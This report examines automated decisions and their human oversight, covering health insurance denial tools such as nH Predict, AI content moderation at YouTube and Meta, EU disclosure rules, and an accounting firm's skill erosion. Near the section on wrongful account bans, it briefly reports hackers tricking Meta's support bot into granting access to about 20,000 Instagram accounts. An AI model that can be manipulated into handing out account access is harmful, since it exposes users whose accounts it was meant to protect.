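The tool in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, estimates how much care older patients should need while recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. These patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's traditional Medicare insurance. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, built the tool from the records of about six million patients. It bases each estimate on the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.

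The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, November 2023) describes the two original cases. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care that July. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, aged 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the company stopped paying again after 40 days.

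UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict "is not used to make coverage determinations". It says the tool helps staff tell families and facilities what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the company also says that qualified physicians decide medical necessity.

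Both accounts could be partly true, since a prediction can shape a decision that a physician formally makes. naviHealth's internal documents suggest one way this might have happened. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that in 2023 the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool had projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry and relies here on reporting by the news site STAT. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff would have had more room, but they would have had to offset a longer stay for one patient with shorter stays for others.

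In 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. He let them sue for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court later refused the company's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases.

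The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how its nH Predict tool works, what savings it expected and whether anyone designed the tool to supplant physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators involved in denials for 300 potential class members, according to ArentFox Schiff. The order leaves open whether nH Predict decides coverage. It cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the pandemic and other changes in those years may also have contributed.

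The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases both depend on whether a doctor made the decision, as each company had promised and, in Cigna's case, as California law allegedly required. A company can fail that test even if every denial was medically correct, so either case could end without anyone learning how many were wrong. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs base their measure of damages on the missing review, arguing that members overpaid because their premiums covered a review by clinicians that they did not get. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows UnitedHealth trying in August to add a defence, the filed-rate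 doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that the company had known of their theory for more than two years.

### What a clinician's signature secures

A signature requirement guarantees that a qualified person's name is on the denial. To know whether that person made the decision, a regulator would need to examine the conditions under which they signed.

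Time is the easiest to check. An insurer's logs should record how many denials each doctor issued and how long the doctor spent on them. A regulator can calculate the average time per denial without understanding the software or reopening any patient's case. An average of 1.2 seconds would be enough to show that the doctor wasn't properly reviewing the cases. An average of ten minutes would show only that the doctor had time to read something.

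The information the reviewing doctor can see matters as much. PxDx uses procedure and diagnosis codes, and nH Predict compares a patient with other patients. A reviewer can't learn from the codes or the comparison that a patient cannot yet climb the stairs to his bedroom. She needs the therapist's notes for that, and the insurer has to show them to her or make them easy to open.

The reviewing doctor also needs the authority to disagree with the software. If she can confirm a denial with one click but must write a justification and consult a supervisor to approve the treatment, the process favours denial. If doctors rarely overturn proposed denials, they may be deferring to the software. The insurer could check by giving some cases to doctors who cannot see the proposal, as in the earlier example of the lender and its borderline applicants.

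Performance targets can undo all of this, because a care coordinator with a full file and an hour to read it still has a reason to agree with the tool if her employer measures her by how closely she follows it. She may not sign anything herself, but coordinators deal with patients and facilities and make recommendations, so a medical director may receive a case that someone with a target has already shaped. The Minnesota court recognised this when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce performance and pay records for coordinators as well as medical directors.

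A doctor who signs under these conditions could become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, though the patients in both cases have sued the companies, not the doctors.

### Why winning 90% of appeals is not a 90% error rate

The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. News reports and social media posts have presented the first figure as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. If 0.2% is the share of denials that were appealed, patients appealed 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18 of those appeals. The appeal results don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

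National figures give firmer evidence on appeals, but they also don't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior-authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. Of every 1,000 denials, about 120 were appealed, 96 were reversed on appeal, and 880 were never challenged. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on how many of those 880 were wrong.

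| If this share of unchallenged denials would fail on appeal | Wrong denials among the 880 | Wrong denials among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96 (about 10%) |
| 10% | 88 | 184 (about 18%) |
| 50% | 440 | 536 (about 54%) |
| 80% | 704 | 800 (80%) |

The published figures are consistent with every row, and also with rates higher than the last row's if the patients with the strongest cases were the least able to appeal.

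Appealed denials may be wrong more often than the rest, because a patient is more likely to appeal if her doctor thinks the insurer has made an obvious mistake and offers to write a letter, and less likely if the plan plainly excludes the treatment. But illness can also keep patients with good cases from appealing. Tetzloff had a wife who could appeal for him. A patient recovering alone from a stroke might have had just as good a case and gone home, or paid, without appealing.

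Reversal on appeal is an imperfect measure of error. Doctors often send new documents with an appeal, so the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file. Patients can also lose appeals they should have won. Lokken's family lost several, and their current dispute is partly about whether those decisions were right.

In Michigan, the results of appeals were a fairly good guide to the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but this became clear only when the state later reviewed those findings. Judges upheld only 8% of the computer-determined findings that came before them. The state's review reversed 85% of the unchallenged automatic ones, though its rule on unanswered questionnaires raised that figure.

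An insurer could find out the same way, by auditing a random sample of unchallenged denials. Suppose clinicians who had no part in the original decisions re-examine 200 of them and would approve 60. That 30% rate implies about 264 wrong denials among the 880. Adding the 96 reversals gives an overall error rate of about 36%. An insurer that loses four in five appeals already has good reason to pay for this audit.

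### State and federal rules in late 2026

Four states passed laws in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care on their behalf, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law, for example, requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it. Seven more acts followed in 2026 and are summarised in *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide from the industry association RISE.

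| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny on medical grounds; insurers report yearly on AI-aided denials |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but cannot be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | Decisions must reflect the patient's own circumstances; insurers certify their accuracy monitoring each year |
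| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews each medical denial before it goes out; insurers audit the AI's accuracy |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider must review and approve each denial |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Denials rest on the reviewer's independent judgement; insurers publish approval and denial statistics |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A person must review any decision to pay a claim at a cheaper billing code |

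RISE counts more than a dozen states with such laws, including earlier ones in California and Texas. Digital Health Insights cites a KFF count of nine in April 2026, before some of the new laws passed.

RISE's summaries mention no minimum time for a review and no ban on targets, so a doctor could plausibly comply with several of these laws while reading very little. The reporting requirements may do more to expose such cursory reviews. Maryland insurers must now report their denials every quarter, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. In Texas, the commissioner can inspect an automated review system at any time. A regulator with these powers could have noticed a doubling of denials for nursing care without a Senate inquiry.

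State laws also don't reach a large part of the market. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits, exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from most state insurance law, and these plans cover most workers with employer coverage. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what this means for AI. According to KFF, however, the department sued a large claims administrator for denying claims automatically without assessing medical necessity in each case, and the administrator settled by setting up a fund for the patients.

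Federal rules from 2023 prohibit Medicare Advantage insurers from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. When a private insurer manages care under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any denial.

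The state laws may not last. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 calling for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and that the Justice Department set up a task force the next month to bring those challenges. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override these laws. Congress could, and the administration has asked it to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome.

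The government is bringing AI review into traditional Medicare, which has so far required prior authorisation for very few services. Potter puts the 2023 total at fewer than 400,000 reviews, about one for every hundred people covered. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction pilot, known as WISeR, began in January 2026 and pays technology companies to review requests for selected services in six states. Only a licensed clinician may deny a request. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial interest in denials, much as Michigan's agency had a financial interest in fraud penalties.

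The number of requests the companies deny and the money Medicare saves cannot show whether the pilot works, because both figures rise whether reviewers stop wasteful treatment or treatment that patients need. Medicare could find out which is happening by having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of denials and approvals, then using its own records to see how the patients fared.

### When the insurer's settings become evidence

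In many US states, policyholders can sue an insurer for bad faith if it unreasonably denies a valid claim. They can recover other losses on top of the claim, and sometimes punitive damages. They usually have to show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its decision and knew this or did not care.

That is difficult to prove against a claims handler who made a judgement and wrote two lines about it. Software leaves a better record, because somebody chose the threshold at which it refuses a claim and probably wrote down why. Suppose the home insurer from the earlier example tests two settings for roof claims. The stricter setting would save £3 million a year, but the test shows that it would refuse 800 valid claims. If managers choose it anyway and plan no further checks, a policyholder's lawyer has evidence of what they knew, and that evidence applies to all 800 claims.

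Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, by attorneys who argue for policyholders, advises policyholders to seek an AI tool's training data and suggests that software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that the principles in the UnitedHealth discovery order apply to other kinds of insurance.

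The order indicates what a court considers relevant. UnitedHealth does not have to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or medical guidelines, but it must produce documents on the development goals, projected savings and staff incentives, along with the records of its internal AI Review Board. Those documents bear more closely on good faith than the code would, because they concern why the company adopted the tool and how it supervised it.

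The UnitedHealth plaintiffs also sued for insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), but only their claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Members of most employer plans cannot sue for bad faith, because ERISA displaces such claims and generally limits members to recovering the benefit they should have received. An insurer that wrongly denies a $500 test under one of these plans therefore risks little more than having to pay the $500 later.

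Where bad-faith claims are available, they can also discourage insurers from checking their tools, as the threshold tests at Merrill did. A home insurer that never compares its two settings creates no memo that a lawyer could find. Colorado's accuracy audits and Alabama's annual certificates reduce the advantage of not checking for health insurers, who must monitor the tool even if they expect unfavorable results.

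## Content moderation: YouTube in 2020 and Meta since 2025

Under the health insurance rules, software may approve a treatment but only a clinician may deny it. Online platforms have generally not restricted their software in this way. It can remove a post without human review, and a post it fails to flag stays up without anyone having decided that it should. YouTube had to rely more on software in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted its automatic removals in 2025, then in 2026 began shifting most of its human reviewers' work to AI.

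### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a post, software checks it against known illegal material and estimates how likely it is to break the platform's rules. Suppose a platform removes a post within seconds if it scores above 0.95, sends it to an exception queue for a reviewer if it scores between 0.60 and 0.95, and otherwise leaves it up. The author of a removed post can appeal. Anyone who sees a harmful post that stayed up can report it, which may bring it to a reviewer for the first time.

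The routine stream therefore contains two kinds of unseen error: harmless posts the software removed and harmful posts it left up. Lowering the removal threshold to 0.85 would catch more harmful posts but also remove more harmless ones. The platform needs better software or more reviewers to reduce both kinds of error at once.

Before the pandemic, YouTube normally had people check what its software flagged. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter because the videos broke no rule. Their decisions also trained the software and gave YouTube feedback on the software's accuracy.

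### YouTube chooses to remove too much

With far fewer reviewers available from March 2020, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

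| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Tubefilter (2020) reported the removals, MyJoyOnline reported the appeals, and The Verge Today reported the reinstatements. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives only 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Creators appealed about 3% of removals in each quarter, whichever first-quarter count is used.

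Appeals doubled largely because removals did. Creators were hardly more likely to appeal a removal, even though YouTube acknowledged that its software was making more mistakes, so a manager who watched only the appeal rate would have seen nothing wrong. But the share of appeals that succeeded also doubled. Although some of the reinstated videos came from appeals made in the previous quarter, that increase is too large to dismiss.

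The 160,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of those YouTube removed. If half of its other removals were also mistakes, YouTube removed about 5.7 million harmless videos. As with insurance denials, the people who appealed were not a random sample, so the real number could be very different.

The episode shows what happened when a company removed many videos that reviewers would normally have had the chance to clear. It does not isolate what reviewers contribute, because YouTube lowered its threshold for removal when it lost staff, and people may have uploaded different things during lockdown. The figures also omit the harmful videos that YouTube missed, so they do not show whether the extra removals were worth it.

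Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had between one and ten. YouTube could reasonably present this as evidence that it acted quickly, but it also means that for about two thirds of the removals, hardly anyone except the uploader could have noticed a mistake.

YouTube limited the harm that mistaken removals could do to creators. It usually issues a strike when it removes a video for breaking its rules. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, one strike stops a creator from posting for a week, and YouTube terminates the channel after three strikes within 90 days. During the pandemic, YouTube issued no strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence in the decision. It also assigned more staff to appeals. Michigan's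 MiDAS, by contrast, imposed a fourfold penalty directly after a questionnaire went unanswered.

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's description of the machines as "overzealous censors". YouTube had said it would send returning reviewers where they would have the most impact, so it gave them back only part of the work.

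### Meta narrows its filters

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would cut back its automatic enforcement. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the change as a return to Meta's roots in free expression. Meta's filters had looked for any violation of its rules, but would now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported a post. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the filters would also need "much higher confidence" before removing anything.

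In December 2024 Meta removed millions of posts every day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The company audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025 and had fallen by more than 75% by its next report (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)).

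A platform can make fewer mistakes without becoming more accurate if it removes fewer posts. If 15% of removals are wrong, a million removals will include 150,000 mistakes, and half as many removals at the same error rate will include 75,000. SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that this partly explained Meta's improvement, because the company was looking for fewer violations. Removals of hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also loosened its rules on hate speech, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer did.

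Later that year Meta began publishing a better measure, precision, which is the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

Meta emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People posted hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so a rate just below 0.1% would mean more than 100 million wrong removals. The rate can also change quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

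### How much harmful content stayed up

Precision covers only the posts that Meta removed. For harmful posts that stayed up, the company publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. To produce it, reviewers label a sample that includes posts nobody flagged. This form of audit sample can reveal errors that appeals and reports miss. TD Bank had nothing comparable for its unmonitored payments.

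Each of Meta's reports compares prevalence with the recent past and describes most areas as broadly stable. The figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook look less reassuring when compared across reports.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More violating posts, and its own efforts to reduce mistakes |
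| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months. At 0.2%, someone viewing 250 posts a day would see one such post every two days on average. Part of the increase came from new training that changed what reviewers counted. But Meta attributed some of the first rise to its work on wrongful removals, an expected trade-off after it raised its thresholds. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, while nudity fell in the first half of 2026 after Meta used language models to find posts its older software had missed.

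Meta's prevalence estimates may become harder to interpret. In March 2026 the company announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models enforce the rules and label the sample, a harmful post that both miss will stay up and be counted as harmless. Meta could guard against this by having people label part of the sample without seeing the model's label.

### Wrongful account bans

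Losing an account does far more harm than losing a post, because the user may also lose customers or years of photographs and messages. In July 2025 BBC News reported on three Instagram users whom Meta had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored their accounts after journalists raised the cases. Few people banned this way can expect a journalist to take up their case, and some will be reluctant to tell anyone what Meta accused them of.

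Nobody outside Meta knows how common such mistakes are. Meta's precision figure covers posts, not accounts. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts include only the cases the group learned about, and more people may have reported bans to it as it became better known. Some of the bans may also have been justified.

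Meta says people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how the company disables accounts.

Users who need help often deal first with Meta's AI support assistant, which can explain a removal, set out appeal options and reset a password. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers tricked a Meta support bot in 2026 into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Bank of America's automated filter for fraud reports had the opposite fault, because it shut out honest customers. Both failures were in the channel that users needed when something else had gone wrong.

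### Product reviews by questionnaire

Meta has applied the same division of work to its own products. For years, staff reviewed new features and changes to its algorithms for risks to privacy, to children and to public debate. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. The product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements.

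Staff still review some projects, including those that raise new risks, but no longer by default. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". However, the documents show that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

The weakness is that the team seeking to launch describes its own project and largely decides whether to ask for a human review. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, its former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises". An honest team can also miss a risk it doesn't know enough to recognise, and its answers will then look like those of a team with nothing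 to report.

Counting reviews is also misleading here. A wrong decision about the system that recommends posts can affect billions of people, whereas one about a single post affects its author and the people who might have seen it. Even if 90% of product changes are minor, a single mistake among them could do more harm than thousands of wrongful removals.

Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits could expose teams that understate their risks, but only if the auditors know the work well enough to see what a questionnaire left out. In October 2025 the company cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, the executive in charge, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology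 Takes Over Jobs*).

### AI takes over the review queue

Meta's early use of language models in moderation was modest: in 2025 it used them to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This let reviewers spend more time on posts that probably broke one, but it meant that no reviewer would see any harmful post cleared this way.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The contractors include reviewers from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta promised to switch only where the AI had consistently done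 better than its existing methods.

By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that had once gone to people, and Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year (heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026)). The 90% refers to review tasks, though some headlines reported it as a plan to replace 90% of the staff. Meta had also cut 8,000 jobs in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

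With this change, AI also decides much of the exception queue. Older software flags posts it can't classify with confidence, and a language model then decides them. The model may well be better at recognizing satire or slang than the older software, but a case can now be escalated without reaching a person.

In Meta's tests, the new AI systems wrongly remove 13% fewer posts than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, AI found twice as much violating content as the review teams and cut mistakes by more than 60%. Another system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta's published precision held steady on Facebook and improved on Instagram while the AI was taking over.

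Meta employees told the Guardian in November that some teams had lost about half their staff, and that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English. "It's been really a mess," one said (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Another found it much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case. Meta rejects any suggestion of political bias and points to its test results and its appeals process.

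Both accounts could be accurate. An average improvement of 13% is consistent with much worse results in a language with few speakers, or during an election when people start using words in new ways. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but a system can cover a language without understanding it well. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that weak command of a language or its context can lead platforms to remove both too much content and too little. Results for each language would do more to settle the dispute than another global average.

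The models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. As reviewers leave, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train or check the models. In 2020, YouTube described human review as necessary for training its software, and a company that replaces nine tenths of its human review will need another source of training data.

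### What EU law makes platforms disclose

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies, which choose what to measure and sometimes report it incorrectly. Google, for example, revised YouTube's reinstatement figures for a quarter of 2023 because of bugs in its reporting system (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*). The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, gives users and regulators more information.

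A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user why. It has to identify the law or rule that the user broke and the facts it relied on, say whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission maintains. Researchers can use it to see how often a platform removes posts automatically, but they can't tell which removals were wrong because the database does not contain the posts.

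The Act also requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which addresses the complaint of Meta's employees, at least for European languages. Meta told the Oversight Board that its EU reports also list account restrictions and the reasons for them by country. A published error rate still depends on which decisions the company rechecks and who rechecks them.

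A user can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It may still use AI to prepare the answer, so, as with Cigna's doctors, it is unclear how much the person does before approving it. The Act sets no minimum time for the review.

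A user who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the process in good faith but does not have to follow the result. It usually pays most of the cost, which gives it a reason to take its own complaints process seriously and settle disputes earlier.

### What overturn rates can show

The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies dealt with roughly 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in a little over half of the cases they closed. That is close to YouTube's 50% in 2020, but the two rates measure different things, because YouTube was reviewing its own recent removals and the dispute bodies hear from people determined enough to take a case outside the company.

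Like the share of insurance appeals that patients win, this figure is not an error rate, and the 1,800 disputes are a tiny fraction of the platforms' decisions. Some bodies also rule for the user by default when a platform fails to send them the post, so a reversal may reflect missing evidence.

Changes in the rate are hard to interpret too. A platform that corrects its obvious mistakes when users first complain will send only difficult cases to the dispute bodies, and may lose few of them. If it stops correcting those mistakes, it will lose more disputes even if its original decisions are as accurate as before. A high rate can therefore result from a poor complaints process as easily as from poor software. The dispute bodies' decisions are most useful individually, because an explanation of why one removal was wrong may reveal a fault that affected thousands of other posts.

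### People harmed by posts that stay up

Most of these safeguards apply when a platform removes a post. The user who posted it gets a notice, a reason and a chance to appeal. When software leaves a harmful post up, the person whom the post defames or defrauds is not notified and may not know the post exists.

When someone reports a post as illegal, the Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell them what it decided. They can challenge a refusal to remove the post, first with the platform and then before a dispute body. But they have to find the post first. If the post is cruel but legal and breaks only the platform's own rules, their right to challenge a refusal is much less clear.

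She will also find it hard to hold the platform liable. American law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In the EU, a platform is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, although a sufficiently clear report can give it that knowledge. This rule could have tempted platforms not to look for illegal posts, as the threshold tests at Merrill might tempt a bank. The Act reduces the temptation, because a platform does not lose its protection merely by searching for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith.

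A platform's removal figures are weak evidence of how much fraud it missed. Meta said it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, so it removed almost 13 million only after a report. The advertisements it never removed are not in these figures, and their victims may not connect a loss with something they clicked on weeks earlier. In early December 2026 the EU alleged that Meta was not doing enough to protect its users from such advertisements, according to Digital Journal's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). A regulator can act for victims who never complained, but usually only after the harm has become widespread.

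Meta's 2025 policy relies on user reports for less severe violations. That works reasonably well for a public post with many readers. But when classmates bully someone in a private group, she may be unable to see the posts, and the members who can see them may not want to report them.

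## An accounting firm that forgot how its software worked

In 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe replaced some of its software and discovered that its accountants could no longer do work they were legally responsible for. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, call the firm AccComp to protect its identity. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and the accountants in the study keep the books for outside clients such as energy companies. Bad software had caused much of the trouble in Michigan, but AccComp's old program had worked so well for seven years that hardly anyone needed to understand what it did.

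### What the accountants handed over

The work was fixed asset accounting, which tracks the value of a client's buildings, machinery and vehicles as they age. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, a process called depreciation. In AccComp's country, the accounts and the tax return can use different depreciation figures, and someone has to track the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts write off €10,000 a year for ten years, while its tax return writes off 25% of the remaining value each year. After one year, the machine's remaining value is €15,000 higher in the accounts than in the tax return. After three years the gap is almost €28,000, and from the fifth year it shrinks. A large client may have thousands of assets bought in different years, and a mistake that nobody corrects for several years is very hard to trace. The law gives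 little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of their asset accounting by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the figures, tracked the differences and produced a report in the same layout as the tax office's own form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed and supplied explanations that accountants could use if the tax office asked questions. A help function showed how FAMSyst had reached a figure.

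FAMSyst prepared every report, and the accountants were responsible for checking each one before it went to the tax office. The firm had no separate queue for exceptions.

### Seven years without checking

The researchers found the problem by accident in November 2016. They were interviewing 13 AccComp employees about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed asset work without the old software. The researchers returned with narrower questions and also interviewed two managers at the vendor and a director of the national accounting association. By 2020 they had conducted 25 interviews with 16 people.

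Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after FAMSyst arrived, so the study depends on what people remembered. Only four of those interviewed had lost skills themselves. But their accounts agreed, and few firms would let outsiders document such an embarrassing episode.

Before FAMSyst, an accountant had to follow each calculation, keep up with tax law and check the finished report. Afterwards, all three came to seem unnecessary. The accountants rarely opened the help function. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the rules were already in the software. When the tax office queried a report, Mary copied FAMSyst's explanation into her reply. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

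Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived and had never learned the finer points as well as Sue had. Some of the skill AccComp lacked in 2015 was therefore something its newer accountants had never learned.

The firm did take one precaution by appointing a "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on what they learned. But the other accountants did not have to attend those courses, and nobody assessed what they knew. Much of the firm's expertise ended up with one person.

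The accountants had good reason to trust FAMSyst, because the tax office had often queried their reports before 2008 and hardly did afterwards. But those queries had also been their main source of feedback on whether they understood the work. Some of the evidence that FAMSyst was always right also came from people who had stopped checking it.

### What happened when the software went

In 2015 senior managers decided to run everything on one standard accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much of that work FAMSyst had been doing. The accountants had to go back to Excel. The key user disliked the decision and soon left.

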